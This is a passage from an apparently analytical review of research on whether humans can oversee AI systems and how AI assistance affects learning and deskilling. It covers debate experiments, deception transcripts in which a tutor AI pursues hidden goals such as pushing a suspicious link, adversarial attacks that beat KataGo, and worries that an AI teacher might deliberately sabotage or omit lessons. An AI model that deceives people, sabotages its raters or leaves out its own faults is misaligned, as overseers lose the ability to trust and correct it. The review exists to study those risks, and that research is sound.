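The left side is the AI's errors that the overseer corrects, and the right side is the AI's correct answers that the overseer overrules. Help that persuades people to agree with the AI when it is right increases $a$. But even if $a$ reaches 100%, accuracy only gets back to $r$, which the AI achieves without an overseer, unless the overseer also catches some of the AI's mistakes.

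In the test by Xu and colleagues, the AI was right on 46 of 122 questions and wrong on 76. With help, people corrected the equivalent of about 19 wrong answers and spoiled about 18 right ones. Their accuracy was 38.3%, and the AI's was 37.7%. The condition becomes much harder to meet as systems improve. If an AI is right 95% of the time and the overseer still catches 24.6% of its errors, the overseer can afford to spoil only about one in 77 of its correct answers. (This counts all errors equally. If a missed error costs far more than a false alarm, an overseer can be worth having at a lower standard.)

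Xu and colleagues attribute the missing gain to over-reliance, and report that people adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the AI was wrong. That may be right, but people with help did no worse on those questions than people without it, so on balance they didn't give up good judgement they would otherwise have used. Laypeople got fewer than one in five questions right unaided, and experts might have made much better use of the same suggestions. Even the "unaided" comparison group could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

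The deception transcripts show where people might add the most. In one set, an AI posing as a tutor had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link or obtaining somebody's email address. People were better at noticing the attempts to get an email address, and GPT-5-mini was better at noticing the links. An organisation could in principle give each the cases it is good at, but it could not have used GPT-5-mini's confidence to decide which cases needed a person, because across all the deception transcripts that confidence did not predict whether the model was right.

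The researchers also tried having the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain ones to people. This gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. The AI's smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people were never asked to judge that.

### Two AIs arguing, or one advising

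Showing people both sides of a question may protect them from accepting one AI's mistakes. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend convincingly than to refute. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round version in their fact-checking task, and it neither helped nor hurt. People may have ignored it because it doubled the amount of text and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

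In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a longer version as part of a set of experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about. In one pair about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then given up. Each person picked a statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

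Among the 92 people who judged the same pair of statements before and after the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Nineteen people changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. Their accuracy showed no real change (51.3% to 48.8%), but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

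The result suggests that people couldn't tell, by questioning the adviser, whether it was arguing for the true statement, and that they still came away more confident. It doesn't show that advice from a single AI is useless. The adviser argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so if it was equally persuasive either way, average accuracy couldn't rise. An adviser that is usually right would presumably raise accuracy.

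The benefit of debate is less certain than the p-value alone would suggest. The debate group had started 10 points lower than the adviser group, so it had more wrong answers to correct. Its final score of 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing, because someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Accuracy was higher when Carro and colleagues afterwards sorted people who had read a debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. These groups were right 65.3% of the time. Individual judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements reached that level.

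Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, which would mean that people learn something from it. They had 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then judge a different pair on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first pair, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second pair, after it. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

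The p-value of 1.0 comes from testing whether 58.4% is better than the 50% that people would get by guessing, not from comparing it with 50.6%. The researchers also adjusted it for the many tests they ran, using a method that increases p-values and caps them at 1. Without the adjustment, 52 right answers out of 89 would give a p-value of about 0.14. These data therefore can't distinguish an effect of debate on related questions from guessing, but they don't show that debate had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on the second pair runs from 49% to 67%, which is consistent with no benefit or quite a large one.

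The researchers also argue that people did about as well on the related pair (58.4%) as others did on the pair they had read about (57.6%). But the groups were so small that the true difference could plausibly be 13 to 15 points in either direction. The related pair was also a different question, so it may just have been easier. The researchers could have tested this by having another group answer it without reading any debate.

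Even a clear result would have shown only that people can apply facts they learn from a debate to related questions. For example, someone who learns that supersonic airliners carried passengers can work out that a famous crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. That doesn't necessarily make them better at judging debates, or at judging claims about a technology that no AI has just explained to them.

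### A weakness that people learned to exploit

Go offers better evidence of a skill that lasts. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

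The first attacker won by making KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo played well above the level of the best humans, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. But the attacker is not a good Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

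Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to use the same method without a computer. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people then used the method to beat KataGo and four other strong programs.

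This case comes closer than the AlphaZero and retinal studies to proving that AI can teach people a skill. Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness. After a program found it, people learned the attack, used it unaided, and applied it to opponents that the program had never trained against. Pelrine, who had helped make the discovery, was not a typical learner, but some of the others who learned the attack were outsiders.

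A skill like this loses its value if the system's makers fix the fault. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to a small fraction of its practice games in December 2022. By May 2023 the program could beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without searching ahead, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. The others were nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and a Go program built on a different type of neural network.

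| Defended program | Games won by a newly trained attacker, with the program searching 65,536 positions per move |
| --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 78% |

The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research. At 4,096 positions per move, still far beyond human strength, that attacker won 65% of its games. Adding ring positions and alternating attack with defence both protected KataGo against attacks used in its training, but none of the three defences held against new ones. The new attacks were mostly variations on the ring, with a different shape or a different group of stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that these variations make little difference to people, who can explain the general idea to a novice.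 A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand. The retrained versions of KataGo seem to have learned particular rings without learning the general idea that people understood.

Someone who knows a trick for beating the Go program KataGo can look at a board where KataGo's estimated chance of winning is 99% and see that it is about to lose. KataGo would easily beat them in an ordinary game, but they still have verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker. So overseers can catch some of a system's mistakes without matching its overall ability, and telling them what a particular mistake looks like can be enough.

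This result may not generalise far. Knowing about rings doesn't help anyone judge KataGo's ordinary moves, which are almost always better than a person's. An attacking player also sets up the situation on purpose, whereas an overseer has to recognise unexpected errors during routine work. And it is easy to settle who was right in Go, because the game ends and anyone can count the points.

### When the teacher is the system under oversight

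The Go players learned from a program that researchers had trained to beat KataGo. They could not have learned the same thing from KataGo, because it evaluated the ring incorrectly. Most overseers won't have an independent teacher like this. An engineer who wants to understand a coding agent's failures will probably ask the agent, or another assistant built on a similar model.

An AI teacher may make the same errors as the system a person is overseeing. The ring attack worked on at least six strong Go programs from different developers. If a player had used one of them to check another's evaluation of a ring, both would probably have been wrong, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Xu and colleagues list shared blind spots among the main weaknesses of using AI to oversee AI.

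A teacher can also be selective. Suppose the agent gives the online shop's engineer correct and useful lessons on looking for missing tests and for described changes that aren't in the code. If it doesn't also teach her that its fixes sometimes block legitimate orders, she will approve the faulty payment change with more confidence. The agent might leave this out because it has no way of recognising the error, but the omission could also be deliberate. Jain and colleagues warn that more capable systems may learn to sabotage the process people use to rate them, and conclude that people shouldn't fully trust AI raters until there are better ways to monitor those raters.

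Good teaching also creates trust. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, ordinary conversation with an adviser raised people's confidence by 16 points but did not raise their accuracy. Learners' sense that they have understood an AI is therefore weak evidence that they have. An overseer who has spent weeks learning from a system may also be more likely to trust it when in doubt, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

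### The case for letting models explain themselves

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that people should learn from the AI system itself. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Most of it is what they call "inspective", meaning that researchers examine the model's internal parts. In agentic interpretability, the model helps explain itself. Over a long conversation, it keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands and chooses its explanations accordingly, while the user develops an understanding of how the model works.

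They argue that a good teacher has to know the student in order to set tasks slightly beyond what the student can do alone. A list of important pixels or a diagram of a circuit is the same for every reader, but a language model could notice that a chess player understands sacrifices and struggles with slow positional play, and design puzzles to match. It could also coin a word for an idea that has no human name and discuss the idea with the player until the player understood it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to work from examples alone.

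Kim and colleagues also think the timing matters. In 2025 they judged that models were still mostly cooperative and that most of what they had learned was not yet beyond human understanding. They argue that if people don't use this period to learn, they may fall too far behind to catch up. The paper is a proposal whose main examples are hypothetical, so it doesn't show that anyone becomes a better overseer this way.

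The researchers say the method depends on a cooperative model and may not be the right tool if a model is successfully deceiving people. Conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model, so important behaviour could go unmentioned. For high-stakes work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they think inspective methods may be a better fit. The model's picture of its user could also change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. The approach is hard to evaluate because each person's replies change what the model says next. No two learners get the same lesson, which makes it difficult to run a controlled comparison or work out which part of a conversation helped.

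They do suggest a partial safeguard against deception. Researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, for example by switching off a component and asking what changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence that the researchers can see. They compare this to an interrogation in which the police can check each claim against physical evidence. The safeguard would work only as well as researchers can read that evidence, and their ability to do so is incomplete for current models.

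Overseers can test an AI's lessons without trusting the AI. Kim and colleagues say that results on a final task, such as whether people debug a model faster, remain critical. For oversight, a suitable test would give people new cases with the AI switched off. The right answers would come from a source outside the AI, such as the result of a game, a patient's later diagnosis or a record of which orders the shop sent. The test should include plenty of cases that the teaching system gets wrong, and a comparison group that practised for the same length of time without it. If the taught group catches more of those errors than the comparison group, the lessons worked.

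This addresses the worry about false lessons fairly well, at least where outside answers exist. But Jain and colleagues expect experts to find it harder to supply trusted answers as AI improves, and they suggest that for some questions, such as moral ones, there may already be no good way to get them.

Tests are much worse at catching lessons that the teacher left out, because they can only include the kinds of error that their designers have thought of or happened to collect. In 2021, a Go player could have passed any reasonable exam on KataGo's weaknesses without ever having heard of the ring. The attacker found it by playing game after game against KataGo with winning as its only goal, so nobody had to think of it first. Organisations could look for gaps in what overseers have learned in the same way, but only where they have a score as easy to get and as trustworthy as the result of a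 game. The online shop comes close, since it can compare the orders customers paid for with the orders it sent. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a legal opinion or a research plan.

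## When does learning with AI build the ability to check, and when does it prevent it?

People's scores during practice are a poor guide to what they can do later. Someone who reads a worked solution five times in a row follows it more easily each time but may be unable to reproduce it a week later. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, what people can do during practice, from learning, what they can still do after a delay and in different conditions.

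*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) summarises research on what determines whether learning with AI builds the ability to check or prevents it. People remember an answer better if they worked it out than if somebody told them. A failed attempt also helps when the right answer or an explanation follows it, though not always as much as a successful one. Each use of a piece of knowledge strengthens the memory, which then fades until the next use. The memory lasts longer when the uses are spread over several weeks than when the same number are packed into one afternoon. Practice helps most when it requires the same kind of thinking as the later test.

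An AI assistant that gives people answers takes away many of the attempts they would learn from. But it can also explain a rule and correct a mistake immediately, and few learners have a person who can do that whenever they want. Novices also learn well from worked examples, especially if they explain the steps to themselves, so seeing an answer doesn't always hurt learning.

### A textbook, a chatbot and a tutor

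In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the method in detail. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils did practice exercises and took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

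The researchers varied only how the classes practiced. Some classes used their notes and textbook. Others could also use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had a GPT-4 tutor that was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers supplied this tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
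| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| The same, plus a chatbot | 42.1% (up 48%) | 26.7% (down 17%) |
| The same, plus a guided tutor | 64.5% (up 127%) | 31.7% (no significant change) |

The 17% fall is relative to a low starting score. The chatbot lowered pupils' scores by 5.4 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points. The tutor did not cause this harm, but pupils who had more than doubled their practice scores with it learned about as much as pupils with a textbook.

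The chatbot could have harmed pupils by misleading them or by doing their work for them. The message pupils sent most often was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues sent it ten times for each of the 57 exercises, GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled pupils, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice version it usually got wrong. The researchers found no significant evidence of this for logical errors, which were much more common, and only weak evidence for arithmetic errors. They conclude that pupils mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch" and missed out on the practice.

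Pupils who used the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, although they hadn't. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) similarly reports that people who had practised a game with AI rated their success in a later unaided round more highly than people who had practised without it, although they did not reliably do better. Among 97 people who used a standard assistant, those who scored higher with its help tended to score lower without it (a rank correlation of −0.31).

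### Engineers who met fewer errors

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill closer to oversight than school mathematics is, the ability to read unfamiliar code and find what is wrong with it. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had seven or more years' experience. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant that could write correct code for both. Then they all took a quiz without AI.

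The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others (p = 0.01). (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, so one of the figures is slightly off.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but they offer a plausible explanation. People without AI ran into more errors while coding and had to fix them by themselves. People with AI got less of this experience, which is what an engineer most needs when reviewing an agent's code.

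Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
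| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 86% comes from two people. The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, almost the same as people who had no AI. These ways of working preserved learning, but there is little sign that they improved it.

People chose these patterns themselves, so telling every trainee to ask about concepts and fix their own errors might not help. The four who kept asking the assistant to debug were the slowest of all, which suggests that some were already struggling and might have scored badly whatever they had asked.

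### Who asks for the answer?

A larger set of experiments shows how much this self-selection can matter. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction trials, some people had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solution to each problem. The assistant disappeared without warning after 11 or 12 problems, and everyone did three more alone.

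In the first trial, AI users solved 57% of those three problems and the comparison group solved 74%. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and almost anyone could pass that test with an assistant. They excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 AI users, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In a second trial, the researchers screened people before the AI was available. AI users then solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others (p = 0.019).

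After the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who wanted hints solved 76%, and those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%. People who ignored the assistant should have done about as well as the comparison group, who solved 77%. They must have been better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, although the groups didn't differ significantly on a short, easy pretest. Weaker participants were presumably also more likely to ask for answers, so asking can't fully explain that group's lower score.

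Part of the loss also came from people giving up. Those who had asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% in the comparison group. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so people with something at stake might have kept trying.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to influence how much people relied on AI by varying the penalty for using it. In each puzzle, the 124 participants put six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI help available, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points, while a solved puzzle earned one point.

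All three groups got faster. People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order would be expected if help replaced practice, but the evidence is weak, since even the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups reached only p < 0.10 on a one-sided test. Final accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help.

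Wu and colleagues also found that people who worked on each puzzle for longer before asking for help improved more. The number of requests did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability. The link between time spent working alone and improvement is only just statistically significant, and people again chose for themselves how long to try. But it fits the older research on working answers out, and it suggests an easy rule for trainees, which is to attempt the problem before opening the assistant.

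### Studies that found no loss

Other studies have found no harm, or a gain. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes a 2024 experiment by Karny and others in which people made better decisions in a changing situation while they had AI. Afterwards, the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning that carried over. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people kept some of the benefit of AI when they answered questions without it straight after a task. Because the questions were about that task, the paper doesn't call this learning.

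In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, scores rose by 17% with mathematics help written by ChatGPT and by 1.85% with no help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews two more positive results. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had asked for finished text lost theirs once the assistant was gone. Kumar and others had 968 people practise responding with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts, and they improved by about one standard deviation.

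Some evidence also comes from ordinary work. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI tool suggested replies during live chats. When the tool went down, agents who had used it kept some of their productivity gains. An agent has to decide whether to send each suggestion and then sees how the customer reacts, so using the tool is more like practice with feedback than like copying.

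In most of the studies that found gains, people still did for themselves what the researchers later tested, while in the studies that found losses, the AI often did it for them. This seems to be the best single explanation of the mixed results, but it doesn't mean that more effort is always better. Fan cites a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and others in which students who got only prompts to reflect were less likely to revise their work than students who got direct instructions. Many novices apparently couldn't act on the prompts.

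### A month of judging the news

Very few studies have followed people who use AI to check things. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, people judged whether four pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed each one with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had beforehand removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so the chatbot was close to always right.

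Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy on that item by about 21 points. Accuracy on the new items that followed fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. Accuracy at the start of a session, before the chatbot appeared, fell by 6.8 points, but this drop was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7).

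The chatbot may not have caused the 15.3-point fall. Rani and colleagues had no comparison group that judged the news without it, so boredom or harder later items could also explain the fall. The lack of improvement is easier to believe. After 12 conversations with an assistant that explained its reasoning and pointed to evidence, people were apparently no better at spotting fake news unaided, though that isn't much training.

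### Could an assistant that is always right teach less?

Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, published in October 2026, is an attempt to specify exactly when this could happen. It covers a narrow situation in which a learner sees a claim, some evidence and an AI's verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim. She gives her own judgement, then reads a correct explanation from a source other than the AI.

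If the claim is that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only trial involved trained athletes, the right response is to withhold judgement. A person can reach that answer by asking whether the people in the trial resemble the people in the claim. Trattner calls this a check, and making it gives the person practice with a rule that works on any topic. Copying the AI's correct verdict produces the same answer without any practice. The theory's main assumption is that people learn from the checks they make, and that they learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it.

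The first formula gives the learner's estimate of how reliable the AI is. If somebody tells her that it is right on a share $\rho_0$ of claims, and she has since seen $n$ verdicts of which $m$ were right, her estimate is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\kappa\rho_0 + m}{\kappa + n}$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of observed verdicts that the original statement is worth to her. She then checks the evidence with probability

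$$h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\eta_0+\eta_1(1-\hat{\rho})+c-\ell)}}$$

The probability that she checks the AI rises with her doubt about it, $1-\hat{\rho}$, and with her confidence in herself, $c$, and falls with the effort the check takes, $\ell$. The constant $\eta_0$ sets how often people check an AI they fully trust, and $\eta_1$ sets how strongly doubt affects them. If the task can't be done without the check, the probability is 1.

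Every claim leaves a trace in memory. Its weight $w$ is 1 if she made the check, and a much smaller number $\varepsilon$ if she only read the explanation. The strength of the rule at time $t$ is

$$A(t) = \ln\Big(e^{\beta} + \sum_j w_j\,(t-t_j)^{-d_j}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is its strength before practice, $t_j$ is when she met claim $j$, and $d_j$ is how fast that trace fades. Traces fade faster if she lays them down while the rule is already strong, which is why cramming works badly. Finally, the probability that she recognises that a new claim calls for the rule is

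$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(A-\tau)/\sigma}}$$

with a threshold $\tau$ and some noise $\sigma$. Recognising the rule makes the right response more likely, but does not guarantee it.

### A worked case

Suppose a learner of average confidence ($c=\ell=0$) meets eight claims that call for the same rule, with $\eta_0=-2$ and $\eta_1=10$, both within the ranges Trattner uses. If she believes the AI is always right, she checks each claim with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 12%, which is about one of the eight on average. If she believes it errs on one claim in five, the probability rises to $1/(1+e^{2-10\times0.2})=1/2$, and she checks four on average.

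Suppose an explanation she reads without checking leaves a trace of weight 0.2. The traces then have a total weight of $1+7\times0.2=2.4$ with the trusted AI and $4+4\times0.2=4.8$ with the doubted one. For simplicity, suppose also that all the traces are equally old and fade at the same rate, so that each has 0.04 of its original weight 90 days later, and that the rule's strength before practice was also worth 0.04. With the trusted AI, the strength is $\ln(0.04+0.04\times2.4)=-2.00$. The table uses a threshold of −2 and noise of 0.5. For the last column, suppose that recognising the rule adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the right response over each of the two wrong ones, and that she would otherwise guess.

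| Practice | Claims checked | Strength after 90 days | Recognises the rule | Judges a new claim correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is always right, and she believes it | 1 of 8 | −2.00 | 50% | 51.5% |
| AI errs on one claim in five, and she knows it | 4 of 8 | −1.46 | 75% | 60.5% |
| Any AI, with a task that requires the check | 8 of 8 | −1.02 | 88% | 65.0% |

During practice, the ranking of the first two rows would probably be reversed. The learner with the perfect AI would get nearly everything right by copying it, but three months later she would be the worse judge.

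Telling her that a perfect AI sometimes errs would help for a while. If she gives that statement as much weight as ten verdicts, then after ten correct verdicts her estimate of the AI's reliability rises from 80% to 90%, and her chance of checking falls from 50% to 27%.

Trattner simulated the full model with 1,000 sets of parameters and found smaller effects than in this example, partly because the extra traces fade faster. An AI that errs, and that people expect to err, improved later judgement by a median of 3.6 points over one that is always right. Requiring the check improved it by 5.8 points. Trattner assumed the parameter ranges, choosing them partly so that the effects would be neither negligible nor as large as possible, and the direction of the effects follows from the model's structure. So the simulation doesn't show that people learn this way, and nobody has yet tested the theory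 on people.

### How the theory could turn out to be wrong

Trattner proposes an experiment in which everyone practises with the same AI, which is always right. The researchers would tell half the people that it makes errors at a stated rate. Within each half, some would do a task they can complete by copying the AI's verdict. The rest would have to say which change in how the evidence was gathered would alter the right response, such as running the trial on people who rarely exercise. The verdict doesn't contain that answer, so they would have to do the check themselves. Months later, everyone would judge new claims without AI.

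If the theory is right, people who expect errors should do better after the copying task but no better after the task that requires the check. If expecting errors made no difference after the copying task, that would be strong evidence against the theory, provided that people had believed what they were told. The strict version would also fail if expecting errors helped people who had to check anyway, because doubt would then be helping them learn in some way other than by making them check. For example, they might examine the evidence more carefully or pay more attention to the explanation.

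The experiment is better at refuting the theory than at confirming it. Researchers would need about 530 people in each group to show that any difference after the required check is smaller than 2 points. But in the simulations, even when doubt doubled what people learned from each check, the difference was typically only 0.9 points, because people who check every claim already know the rules well. Giving people fewer practice claims per rule would make the test more sensitive.

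Requiring people to check the AI's answers worked better in the simulations than making the AI err, and it doesn't show anyone wrong answers. So even if the theory is right, it doesn't follow that people should train with faulty AI. An earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, which Trattner describes, is consistent with this. People judging the nutrients in meals learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they made their own choice and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than from just being told whether they were right.

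Errors also don't guarantee that people will check. The chatbot in the Turkish school was wrong about half the time, and pupils still relied on it. They may not have realised how unreliable it was, and they had no independent explanation after each exercise, so this isn't a fair test of the theory. But most overseers are in the same position. An engineer who approves a faulty change may never hear about it, or only months later, and Trattner explicitly excludes everyday oversight from the theory for this reason.

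### Measuring what assistance leaves behind

Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* distinguishes how much an AI tool improves a reviewer's score from how much using the tool has changed her unaided skill. People easily confuse the two. If a reviewer scores 90% with the tool and 70% without it, the 20-point gap doesn't show that she has lost skill, since she might have scored 70% before she ever used it.

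The Epistemic Transfer Effect compares groups with different histories. After a delay, everyone judges new cases without the AI:

$$\text{ETE} = \text{accuracy after practice with AI} - \text{accuracy after some other activity}$$

Tool-Removal Cost compares people who have the same history. Straight after practice with AI, a random choice decides whether the tool is on or off for each new case:

$$\text{TRC} = \text{accuracy with the tool on} - \text{accuracy with the tool off}$$

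Tool-Removal Cost measures only how much the tool helps at the time of measurement, not how much skill its users have lost. A good tool can have a high Tool-Removal Cost even if its users have learned a great deal.

The transfer effect depends on the comparison, so Trattner recommends comparing practice with AI both to no practice and to practice without AI. Suppose that people tested later without the tool score 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no practice, and that turning the tool on adds 20 points. Practice with AI would have helped by 10 points compared with no practice, but no more than ordinary practice. The extra 20 points, which Trattner calls "verification on loan", would disappear when the tool was turned off.

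Bastani and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin both compared AI users with people who practised without AI, and neither study had a group that didn't practise. The studies show that people learned less with AI than they would have without it, which is a step towards never-skilling. They don't show that anyone lost an existing skill, or even that AI users learned nothing. Both studies tested people immediately. Fan reviews one of the few experiments with a long delay, which was run by Barcaui. People who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied in traditional ways.

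In Trattner's study of health claims, 552 adults practised in one of three ways. Some saw the AI's answer first, some had to look at evidence and judge the claim before they saw the answer, and some practised with sources and no AI. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without AI. If anything, the people who had judged first did slightly worse than those who had seen the answer first (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00), though one would expect them to do better. Trattner treats the result as inconclusive because it neither shows a difference nor rules one out.

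The study's AI was always right, which also matters for oversight. The help in the logic puzzles was always right too, and the assistant in the fraction trials had the correct solutions. Experiments like these can show whether people learn to do a task, but not whether they learn when to overrule an AI. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closer, because people had to find faults in code.

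Companies that run AI assistants have far more data than any of these experiments, but it doesn't answer the question either. Usage logs mostly record people using skills they already have (the stock) and reveal little about whether anyone is acquiring new ones (formation). Fan calls this the stock–formation gap. The Anthropic Economic Index, for instance, draws on more than four million conversations with the company's assistant. They show what people asked for and what they got, but not whether those people could have done the task alone, before or after. In a separate set of 574,740 student conversations, Anthropic classed about 47% as "direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. These students seem similar to the pupils who asked "What is the answer?", but nobody has checked whether the students learned less.

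Fan proposes linking consenting users' activity records to their results on later tests without AI, while varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's own attempt. Tutoring platforms with built-in exercises already do something like this. Fan found no study that had done it at meaningful scale for the general-purpose assistants that most students and professionals use.

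## What happens to professionals' unaided skill after routine work with AI?

To find out whether AI has weakened professionals' skills, researchers need to know how well they worked before they began using it and how well they now work without it. Few workplaces keep such records, but colonoscopy clinics often do, so much of the evidence on deskilling comes from them.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. Researchers in Poland and Norway have measured how much doctors find without the software after working with it. One team found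 a decline, another found no change, and a third found an improvement.

### A fall among experienced Polish doctors

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics introduced detection software in late 2021, and from then on, whether it was on depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with software-off examinations from the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

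Unaided detection fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but doctors find these so rarely that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

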